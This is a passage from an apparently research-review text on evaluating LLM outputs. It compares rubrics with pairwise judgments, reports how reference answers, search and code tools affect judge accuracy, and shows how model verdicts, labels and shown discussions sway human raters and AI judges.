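Critics often object that rubrics raise agreement by leaving out whatever is hard to write down. Judges agree more on criteria that are easy to check. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded research reports on 931 criteria and disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or covering a topic in depth. Someone writing a rubric could raise agreement just by deleting the criteria about critical analysis.

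In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for the objection. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks by varying its instructions about qualities such as depth, precision and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers then evaluated the answers. On some tasks they scored each answer using a detailed rubric written by legal experts, and on others they simply chose the better of two answers.

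The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, but their rubric scores did so only 54.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality got the same number of points.

GPT-5.4 also did better, and agreed more with the lawyers, when it chose between answers than when it scored them with rubrics. The average rank correlation between its ordering of the three answers and theirs was 0.38 with pairwise choices and 0.20 with rubrics. Both figures are low, and rather rough because each task has only three quality levels to rank.

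But the better answers were usually longer, so the lawyers may have been rewarding length. To check, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers in 300 comparisons to reverse which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, removing it would leave the lawyers' choices matching the intended order only about 56% of the time, close to the rubric's 54%. Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias here, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions has to be longer.

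Length may also explain why the results of *JudgmentBench* and *RubricBench* seem to conflict. In *JudgmentBench*, the longer answer is usually better, so a judge that relies on an overall impression does well. *RubricBench* includes many pairs in which the longer answer is worse, and a rubric keeps the judge from favoring that answer for its length. Neither dataset shows how much rubrics help on a typical mix of pairs.

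Defenders of rubrics can reply that overall choices contain just as much disagreement but don't show the reasons for it. In the Hawaii example, two overall votes would show only that the raters disagree. The completed rubric shows that they mostly see the same strengths and weaknesses, and that someone needs to decide how much accuracy matters. *SoK* makes a similar point about grading, where a preference alone doesn't give a student the reasons behind it.

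This reply is convincing only if researchers publish the verdicts on each criterion, because a total score, like an overall vote, doesn't show the reasons behind it. The reply also doesn't address qualities missing from the rubric. To detect those, researchers can ask a separate group of raters for an overall choice without showing them the criteria. If most of those raters prefer a response that the rubric ranks lower, either the rubric omits something they care about or they are responding to something superficial, such as length. Reading a sample of the pairs should usually show which is true.

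Evaluators can also use a rubric without adding up points. Yang and colleagues suggest using it to help choose between two answers. *SoK* reports that on US exams, a pairwise judge with a rubric did as well as one that scored each answer separately.

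## Giving evaluators the means to check correctness

Even when a rubric requires a response to be factually correct, evaluators still have to check whether it is. A reference answer, a web search or a test run of the code can help. If this evidence is sound and evaluators use it well, their verdicts should be more accurate and agree more often.

### References the judge writes itself

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 made grading mistakes like the miscounted integers described earlier. They had it grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions in both orders, and counted a failure each time it accepted a wrong answer. With the default prompt, it failed 14 times out of 20. When they told it to solve the problem before grading, it failed 6 times, often because it copied a mistake from the responses. It failed 3 times when they had it solve the problem in a separate call,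 where it couldn't see the responses, and then put that solution into the grading prompt as a reference.

This only works if the judge's own solution is right. MT-Bench comes with 40 reference answers by GPT-4 for its maths and reasoning questions, and *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of them were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer drops a minus sign, so it gives the area as 0 and places the points on a straight line. The correct area is 3, so a judge that relied on this reference would mark down every correct response.

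### References that people write

Krumdick and colleagues corrected the 15 faulty references by hand. They also worked with experts to write 160 new business and finance questions with answers, which took about an hour per question. Six models each answered all 200 questions, for a total of 1,200 responses. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each response as correct, incorrect or unsure. A response counted as incorrect if any part of it was wrong.

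The researchers dropped the 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no consensus, then built two tests. In one, the judge graded a single response as correct or incorrect. In the other, it chose between two responses, exactly one of which was correct. Five of the six models served as judges, with no reference, a reference they had written themselves, or the human reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

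| Task | Questions | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | All | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| | GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| | GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Pairs | All | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| | GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

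For all pairs, these kappas correspond to agreement of at most about 74%, 82% and 93%. (The exact rates depend on how often GPT-4o's verdict flipped with the order, because the study counted a flip as a tie.)

GPT-4o's own reference helped a lot on pairs from questions it could answer, almost as much as the human reference did. On pairs from questions it couldn't answer, its own reference seems to have made its judgments worse. The margins of error on 0.28 and 0.14 are wide, around 0.15 each, but all five judges did worse on such pairs with their own references than with none.

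On questions they had answered wrong, four of the five judges graded single responses slightly better when they used their own references, probably because a wrong reference still leads a judge to reject other wrong responses, most of which contain a different mistake. In a pair, however, one response is always right, and a wrong reference gives the judge no reason to choose it.

This problem is hard to see in the overall figures because GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly. With its own reference, its kappa was 0.64 across all pairs, but 0.78 on the questions it could answer and 0.14 on the rest. The hard questions are usually the ones developers most want to use for comparing strong models.

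A small judge with a good reference can beat a larger one without it when grading single responses. Qwen 2.5 7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63 on this task, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. On pairs, GPT-4o did better, with a kappa of 0.64 compared with 0.56 for Qwen, though the paper presents the small judge's advantage as a general finding.

The judges also did more than look for the response that resembled the reference. Choosing the response by its text similarity to the human reference gave a kappa of 0.38 with the best of several similarity measures, while the weakest judge reached 0.50 with the same references.

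### The analysts had the answers too

The analysts saw the human reference for every question and could look things up, but not with a chatbot. In the four-cell design described earlier, the "no reference" condition is therefore "raters only", and the "human reference" condition is "both". Part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.85 comes from giving GPT-4o information that the analysts already had. The 0.47 is not evidence that GPT-4o judges worse than a finance graduate, because nobody tested the graduates without the reference answers.

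Still, most of the rise is probably a real gain in accuracy. The researchers had each finance answer checked at least twice and designed the questions to have one unambiguous answer, so the analysts' labels should be close to gold labels. The main risk is that analysts and judges both rejected a correct response because it differed from the reference. A separate group of analysts who solved the problems themselves could show how often that happened.

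A model can also write the reference. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared the human references with GPT-4o's verified answers. Kappa was 0.69 with the human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Having an expert check a model's answer may therefore be nearly as good as having one write the answer, and it should usually take less time. However, judges were more likely to accept their own wrong responses than those of other models, and this gap was especially large when they used their own references.

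### When the reference is wrong

On the same questions, a wrong reference was much worse than none. Kappa fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 when people edited the human references to look similar but reach a wrong answer. With a reference taken from an unrelated question, kappa was 0.50, so the judges could apparently ignore an irrelevant reference much more easily than a plausible but wrong one.

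Newer models have the same weakness. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. The models marked each answer without a solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution containing an obvious error, such as a flipped sign or a number ten times too large. The table shows how far the models' marks were from the human marks on average, as a share of the marks available.

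| Marker | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| Average mark from all five models | 12.7% | 8.3% | 31.6% |

The three human markers were off by only 5.1% on average, but this baseline is biased in their favor. They had the correct solution, so only the middle column is a fair comparison. Each marker's own vote also helped decide the majority mark that the study used as the standard.

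When given false solutions, the models often gave correct answers no marks. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers considered perfect. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the models defer to the reference instead of checking the physics. That seems right, though the prompt encouraged deference by telling the models to mark strictly against the solution. Human markers with the same instructions might also have sometimes followed a false solution, but the study didn't test this.

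Without a correct solution to refer to, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. One of these answers calculated the force on the bottom of a swimming pool from the weight of the water but left out the air pressure above it. With the correct solution, only 2 such cases remained. But the number of answers that got full marks from people and zero from all five models rose from 9 to 12. Some of these differed from the solution only in rounding, such as 9.361 yards instead of 9.4.

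Reference material did not improve the ranking of essays, which have no single correct answer. On 55 sets of physics essays marked out of 100, the models' average mark was 13.4 points away from the average human mark. Adding the course's marking guidance only reduced the gap to 12.9 points, while adding five sample scripts with their marks reduced it to 3.2. The rank correlation with the human marks was near zero in all three conditions (0.09, −0.04 and 0.03). The sample scripts moved the models' marks towards the sixties, where most human marks fall, but did not help the models identify the better essays. The human markers hardly agreed on the order either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05 between them.

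### When the judge overrules the reference

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a reference they are supposed to follow. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, "Gianluigi Buffon" might be replaced with another goalkeeper or someone who had never played football. The judge then had to decide whether a response matched the reference it was given, regardless of whether that reference was true.

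On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new references came at random from other questions. Half the responses matched the reference and half did not, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%, and one that relied only on its own knowledge would score close to 0%. GPT-4o apparently rejected many responses that matched the reference because they conflicted with its own knowledge, and rejected others because they didn't match the reference.

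The 13 judges' losses varied widely. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets. On the science questions, Qwen 3 30B lost 49.3 points, but its version that reasons before answering lost only 13.8. However, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss with random references from 48.7 to 66.2 points, while firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced the loss to 34.1.

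Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to conflict between the reference and the judge's prior beliefs. When they replaced the reference with one that matched the judge's own wrong answer, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Judges were also more likely to accept a new reference for facts that change quickly, where their prior beliefs were presumably weaker.

Yeadon and colleagues fault judges for following a false reference, whereas Lee and colleagues fault them for ignoring one. The results are compatible, because GPT-5 followed the swapped references almost perfectly, and the models that deferred to false physics solutions were about as recent as GPT-5 or newer. The physics questions also required calculations, so the models couldn't simply remember the right answer. If newer judges follow references more faithfully, errors in the references will cause more damage than they did with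 GPT-4o.

Whether a judge should follow the references or rely on what it learned in training depends on how reliable the references are. A judge that relies on its training will reject a correct reference about later events, while one that always follows the references will carry every error in them into its verdicts. It would be sensible to have the judge flag its disagreements with the references for a person to review.

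A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested judges on 624 answers to factual questions with lists of acceptable answers. The judges wrongly accepted only 5 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the lists omitted other correct answers. For 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but correct according to human annotators, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with facts retrieved from elsewhere gave 0.65 to 0.78. This comparison favours retrieval because it includes only cases where the references had failed. But it supports the reasonable rule of trusting a match with the reference and looking for more evidence when there isn't one.

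### Letting the judge search and run code

Search and code execution let a judge gather evidence about responses even when nobody has written a reference answer. In Findeis and colleagues' system, a model first answers a few questions about each response, such as whether running code might help check it. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides without tools. If a tool seems useful for only one of the two responses, the system chooses at random between using the tools and leaving the decision to the ordinary judge.

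The fact-checking tool splits a response into individual claims and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then searches the web and checks whether the results support each claim. A second tool runs any code in the response and can write extra tests for it, and a third uses code to check calculations. Finally, a model reads the request, both responses and the tools' findings, and picks the better response. The same model also interprets the search results, and nothing checks whether the websites are right.

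Search raised GPT-4o's score on the planted factual errors described earlier from 63% to 81% with a minimal prompt, but only from 78% to 80% with the more detailed ArenaHard prompt. The ArenaHard prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before comparing the responses, so the judge already has something like a reference answer. Search probably helps more when the errors concern facts the judge doesn't know.

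The human raters' 77% accuracy on the same pairs excludes ties, which made up 18% of their verdicts. Counting each tie as half right lowers their accuracy to about 72%. But the raters didn't have the judge's tools, so the comparison doesn't show that the judge is better than a person who can also look up each claim.

The tools helped most with code. For 310 competitive programming problems, Findeis and colleagues paired a correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges picked the correct solution only 26–42% of the time, worse than guessing. They seem to have preferred the style of GPT-4's code. With tools, the judges could run the code and get evidence that didn't depend on its style. Accuracy rose from 31% to 71% for a GPT-3.5 judge and from 38% to 72% for GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt.

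The results for maths were mixed. On 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, judges with tools were right only about 56% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing with so few problems. A judge using the ArenaHard prompt without tools did better. On another set of maths problems, the judge with tools beat the one with the ArenaHard prompt. The poor result on the first set resembles what Krumdick and colleagues found on questions the judge couldn't answer. A computer will do the arithmetic correctly, but a judge that has misunderstood the problem will probably run the wrong calculation.

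Tools can also make a judge less accurate on tasks where it hardly needs them. On simple coding tasks, where the better judges were already right more than 97% of the time, accuracy dropped by up to 9 points. On general chat and safety comparisons, it fell by less than 2 points, largely because the system left 74% of those decisions to the ordinary judge. The researchers read 30 of the system's mistakes on these comparisons. In 9, it had chosen the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when one response was better because it refused a harmful request. In 18, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

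Search can turn up evidence on both sides, and judges don't always handle that well. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict, with the option of not taking a side. When the evidence was mixed, GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases it had listed evidence against the side it took. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 23 of 33 cases. A judge comparing two responses could easily treat a disputed claim as a plain error.

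### Letting people and judges see programs run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where users can run code before judging it. A user asks for a program, and two anonymous models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results at the same time, so that a faster model gets no advantage. The user can click through a web page, play a game or edit the code before voting for one program, a tie, or "both bad". The site recorded about 14,000 conversations in five months. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which the code had been run.

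They then asked 15 models to predict these votes, first from the text alone and then with the programs' output, such as error messages or a screenshot. The models could choose either program or a tie, which also covered "both bad".

| Judge | Without output | With output |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.7% | 60.0% |
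| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% |

Agreement with the voters rose by 2 to 9 points for 13 of the 15 models. The two exceptions, both versions of InternVL3, lost 8 to 11 points. They did worse on every kind of task except problem solving, where the output is mostly text, so they probably handled the screenshots poorly.

Averaged over the 13 models that improved, agreement rose by about 14 points for diagrams, 7 each for problem solving and scientific computing, 5 for games, and 3 each for web design and creative coding. These figures don't really support the paper's description of the gains as smaller for problem solving. The differences make sense if output helps most when it shows something that is hard to see in the code. One picture can show a whole diagram, but a screenshot of a web page doesn't show what happens when someone clicks a button.

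Like Krumdick and colleagues' analysts, the voters had information that judges that weren't shown the output lacked. Even the judges that were shown it saw only the opening screen and each model's final response, not the whole conversation. Some of the remaining disagreement is therefore due to missing information.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that people judge code more reliably after running it. This is very plausible, but their data can't show it because they have no comparison group of voters who only read the code. The votes are also preferences, with no gold labels to check them against. If one program has a more polished screen, both the voter and the judge could choose it even when the other works better, and agreement would still rise.

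### Whether stronger judges still gain

References helped all five models in the physics study, though not equally. The correct solution cut Claude Opus 4.5's average error by nearly half, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's, which was already the lowest, by only about a quarter. Most of the judges in these experiments are from 2024 and 2025, and stronger judges might need less help.

Tools can still make a large difference if they give the judge new evidence. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, had judges decide whether AI agents had completed 155 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or updating a database. Without tools, a judge saw only a record of what the agent had done. With tools, it could open the finished spreadsheet, query the database or search the web. The F1 score of GPT-5 mini rose from 59.0 to 72.4 out of 100, and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 64.5 to 77.3. (If half of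 the attempts had succeeded, accepting all of them would have scored about 67.)

For budget reasons, Shi and colleagues tested only those two models with tools. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, scored 75.1, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and only slightly lower than DeepSeek with them. A stronger model can therefore make up for some of the missing evidence, but the study doesn't show how much Gemini would have gained from tools. Letting GPT-5 mini reason for longer helped only up to a point. It scored 76.0 at medium effort and 73.8 at high.

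*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on recordings of people using computers. Each recording was paired with either the instruction the person had followed or a similar one they had not. In one case, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon and did everything else correctly. The judges either received the whole recording at once or used tools to look through it. The table shows their accuracy on the 528 harder cases, weighted so that successes and failures count equally.

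| Judge | Whole recording at once | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Of the eight models tested with and without tools, four improved with them and four got worse. GPT-5.5 gained 12 points, so a strong judge can still benefit. The tools let the judge choose which screenshots to examine but added no evidence, and a judge that chose badly could miss the screenshot that mattered.

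GPT-5.5's gain may also come partly from how the researchers prepared the images. Without tools, the four best judges all received screenshots merged four to an image, but GPT-5.5 did not. Its score without tools, 68.6%, might have been higher with merged screenshots, which would make the benefit of the tools smaller.

Neither of these studies used pairwise comparisons, where the effect could be smaller because a stricter judge may still pick the same winner. But on pairs with only one correct response, Krumdick and colleagues' strongest judges gained at least as much from human references as most of the weaker ones. Kappa rose by 0.38 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.32 to 0.39 for the other three judges.

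Whether a reference helps seems to depend mostly on whether the judge could have found the answer on its own. Current models can solve far more problems than GPT-4o could, so many questions that used to need a reference no longer will. Paying an expert to write one is still worthwhile for the questions that remain difficult. A cheap way to look for these is to have the judge answer each question several times before it sees any responses. If its answers differ, some of them must be wrong, and that question should get a verified reference first. This check misses questions where the judge repeats the same wrong answer every time, so an expert should also check a random sample of the rest.

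## Showing evaluators opinions and labels

Raters and judges may see another model's verdict or critique, other people's answers, or a label on part of a response. They can adopt these opinions without checking anything, whereas a reference answer or a test run gives them something to check the response against. In several of the experiments below, raters moved towards a model's opinion even when it was wrong.

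### Raters who saw GPT-4's verdict

In the 2023 MT-Bench study, Zheng and colleagues showed raters GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better.

They may be right, because GPT-4 gave reasons, which could point out a mistake the rater had overlooked. But a rater could also defer to GPT-4 because its explanation was fluent, or because they assumed it was more likely to be right. For example, GPT-4's working on the miscounted integers, described earlier, looked careful but was wrong.

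The study reports no gold labels for these pairs, so it can't show whether raters who switched had learned from GPT-4 or deferred to it. Suppose GPT-4 was right on half of the disputed pairs and the rater on the other half. Switching on 34% of them would raise raters' accuracy on those pairs from 50% to 84% if they switched only where GPT-4 was right, but lower it to 16% if they switched only where GPT-4 was wrong. Agreement with GPT-4 would rise by the same amount in both cases. For a judge and a rater who disagree on a third of all pairs, switching at that rate would raise agreement from 67% to 78%.

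Raters also saw GPT-4's judgment only when they disagreed with it, so they had a reason to move towards its choice and none to move away. Some people change their minds about a close comparison just from looking at it again. A fairer test would ask some raters to look again without seeing any judgment. It would also show raters who had agreed with GPT-4 an equally long argument for the other response.

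In at least 41% of cases, raters called GPT-4's verdict reasonable but kept their own. Both responses were probably defensible in many of these cases, a situation Guerdan and colleagues describe.

### Labels that already contain the model's answer

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment that did have a control group, though the task was labelling rather than comparing. Crowd workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19, with five people labelling each quote. Some groups worked without suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted on the form.

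| Who chose a theme that GPT-4 suggested | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

All three ways of presenting the suggestions had a large effect, so telling people that the suggestions came from AI did little to reduce it. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common when the form had the suggestions already highlighted.

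GPT-4 looked far more accurate when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Its average F1 was 0.79 against those labels, compared with 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had worked alone. Llama 3.1 70B's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, using labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

The assisted labels may have been better, since keeping 20 themes in mind is hard and a suggestion might remind someone of a theme they had overlooked. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19, and without gold labels nobody can say which count is more accurate. But even if the labels had improved, the F1 of 0.79 would be misleading, because GPT-4 was scored against labels that its own suggestions had helped produce.

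Workers' own impressions did not reveal a problem either, since those who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. They worked no faster, taking 66–79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds without suggestions, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

Schroeder and colleagues also warn that agreement between raters rises when they all see the same suggestions. In a pairwise study, this could raise both human–human and judge–human agreement. The gap between the two could then look normal, and a researcher who checked the judge only against the human baseline would not notice that the suggestions had raised both.

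### Critiques, debates and evidence

Researchers have also given raters arguments instead of a verdict alone. These can be critiques, which point out flaws in a response, or debates, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes the results from 2022 to 2024 as promising but mixed. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that writes critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did not beat the model alone. Debate helped only when the debaters knew something the person didn't, for example because only they had read the text.

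In their own experiments, the researchers tested which parts of a model's output help people check facts. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, and the researchers scored their answers against labels from high-quality raters. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority vote 80.6%. A developer would most want people to check the sentences where the assistant is least confident. On the 280 sentences in that group, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%.

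Ten groups, averaging about 72 people each, then rated the low-confidence sentences. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the assistant's output. The table compares three of the groups on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall accuracy | Agreement with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
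| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% | about 58% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | about 62% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 44% | no significant change | about 74% |

The 44% is an estimate that assumes overall accuracy stayed at 69.3%. The last column follows from the two accuracy columns, because each sentence counts as either accurate or inaccurate.

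Quotations and search results were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Adding the reasoning and verdict made raters right more often when the assistant was right, but significantly less often when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The verdict raised agreement with the assistant by about 16 points and the quotations by only about 4, so choosing a design by agreement alone would have meant choosing the wrong one.

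(The two accuracy figures for unassisted raters imply about 67% overall, not 69.3%, so one of the published numbers may be slightly off. The overall gain is therefore more certain than how it divides between the two kinds of sentence.)

Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse on the assistant's mistakes, but those who also saw a confidence score did, even though the assistant's confidence on these sentences was at most 62%. Apparently, raters weren't cautious enough when the score was low. In the debate condition, raters saw two full arguments for opposite verdicts. They didn't over-rely on the assistant, but they also didn't benefit when it was right, and Jain and colleagues suggest that they may have ignored the arguments.

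The best overall system accepted the assistant's confident verdicts and sent the rest to people who saw the evidence. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the assistant alone. Practice may explain some of the two-point gain, though, because the evidence group worked in a later round that people from earlier rounds could join.

With practice, unassisted raters' individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% by the final round, and evidence no longer helped raters. The full output, with verdict and confidence, now made them significantly less accurate than no help. A developer who tests an aid on new raters should test it again after a few months, because skilled raters make more correct judgments that the aid could overturn.

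### Several answers instead of one

Two follow-up studies showed people several of a model's candidate answers instead of a single verdict, in the hope that a list would help them notice when the model's first choice was wrong.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people GPT-5 mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on the questions it was least confident about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. Taking into account how often the model was right, about two thirds of the total gain came from questions where people could simply adopt its answer.

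Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a much larger test with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, on topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans. Raters saw up to three answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from picking the model's top answer. The table shows how often the most common answer among three raters was right.

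| What raters saw | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 76.2% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Up to three answers from Sonnet | 83.5% | 20.6% | 61.7% |

The raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they became much less useful as a check on Sonnet. The share of all questions that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Their accuracy on unsafe plans for AI agents fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, although it rose on safe plans.

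Shuffling the list didn't solve the problem. When the model's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one dataset and 16% on another. A random pick would have found it at least a third of the time. The raters didn't see the model's ranking, so they probably made these mistakes because a wrong answer that appeals to a model also appeals to people, especially when it comes with a reason.

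Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. The assistant also had no web search, while the version of Sonnet it was compared with could search the web for the two factual datasets. On one of those, raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points, so some of the loss in accuracy probably came from giving people a worse assistant than they needed.

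None of these fact-checking and question-answering experiments used pairwise comparisons. There, the rater already has both responses, so a verdict without reasons adds no new candidate answer or facts. It could still sway a rater who finds the choice hard, and independent votes are most useful on those pairs.

### A "Sponsored" label

A label can change how evaluators judge a response even when it contains no opinion about that response. In *LLMAdBench*, the advertising test described earlier, a "Sponsored" label slightly raised agreement among the eight judges but lowered how well they matched the human raters. The results for individual criteria vary much more than these averages. In the table, agreement between judges is the average Cohen's kappa, and the match with raters is the average over the eight judges on held-out pairs.

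| Criterion | Judges with each other, no label | Judges with each other, label | Match with raters, no label | Match with raters, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural flow | 0.364 | 0.452 | 51.3% | 53.7% |
| Visibility of the advertisement | 0.492 | 0.574 | 57.6% | 49.1% |
| Helpfulness of the answer | 0.163 | 0.280 | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| Likelihood of a click | 0.137 | 0.143 | 43.0% | 37.4% |
| Appropriateness | 0.396 | 0.447 | 51.6% | 47.9% |
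| Overall preference | 0.395 | 0.473 | 52.8% | 52.4% |

When the judges saw the label, their agreement with each other on overall preference clearly rose, but their agreement with the raters did not. The label seems to have pushed most judges towards the same advertisement position. Each of the four positions has a preference score, and the scores add up to 1, so 0.25 means no preference. GPT-5.4's score for an advertisement after the end of the answer rose from 0.55 to 0.84, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.69 to 0.85. The raters' score for that position rose too, but only from 0.28 to 0.36.

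With the label, agreement between judges and raters fell most on visibility, by 8.5 points, while judges agreed with each other more. Without a label, raters found an advertisement at the front by far the easiest to notice, with a score of 0.80. The label made advertisements inside the answer easier to notice, and the front position's score fell to 0.61.

With the label, the raters' choices were probably harder for any model to predict, since a small model trained on the human verdicts fell even further than the judges on visibility, from 70% to 54%. The judges' drop therefore doesn't prove that the label misled them.

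Unlike another evaluator's verdict, this label belongs in the evaluation if the finished product will display it, because raters who don't see it are judging a different product.

### Judges who see what others said

In systems where several AI agents discuss a question, a judge may see the whole discussion as well as the final answer. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, tested how this affects the judge's rating. A model answered a factual question after reading comments from six named people, who were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated that answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once without the comments and once with them. The answer stayed the same, so any systematic change in the rating came from the judge.

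The researchers describe judge $j$'s rating of answer $i$ with a score that a further step converts to the five-point scale. When the comments are visible, the score is

$$\mu_{ij} = \alpha_j(\theta_i - \beta_j) + \gamma_j d_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_j$ is how strict the judge is, and $\alpha_j$ is how sharply it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. $d_i$ is 1 if all the comments were right, −1 if all were wrong and 0 if they were split. A positive $\gamma_j$ therefore means that the judge gives higher ratings beside right comments and lower ratings beside wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the estimates were:

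| Judge | $\gamma_j$ |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.637 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.008 |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.172 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.237 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.327 |

Because the judges moved in opposite directions, a researcher who reported only the panel's average might conclude that showing the discussion made no difference. The four open models (all but the two GPTs) have an average $\gamma_j$ of only +0.016, although three of the four clearly reacted to the comments.

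A judge that used right comments as evidence should rate correct answers higher and incorrect ones lower. Because $\gamma_j$ combines both kinds of answer, a positive value doesn't show whether the judge used the comments sensibly or just followed them. The negative values might reflect contrast, with an answer looking better beside wrong comments and worse beside right ones.

Most of these judges are small or old, and they rated single answers. In a pairwise comparison, a judge's reaction to the discussion would cancel out if it raised or lowered both responses' ratings equally, but not if the discussion supported one response or each response came with its own discussion. Guerra and colleagues recommend comparing ratings with and without the discussion and reporting each judge separately.

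### What people expect from a model

Even a model's name can work like an opinion, because people have expectations about the model before they read its output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. An introductory page either described the model correctly or presented it as a better or worse one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

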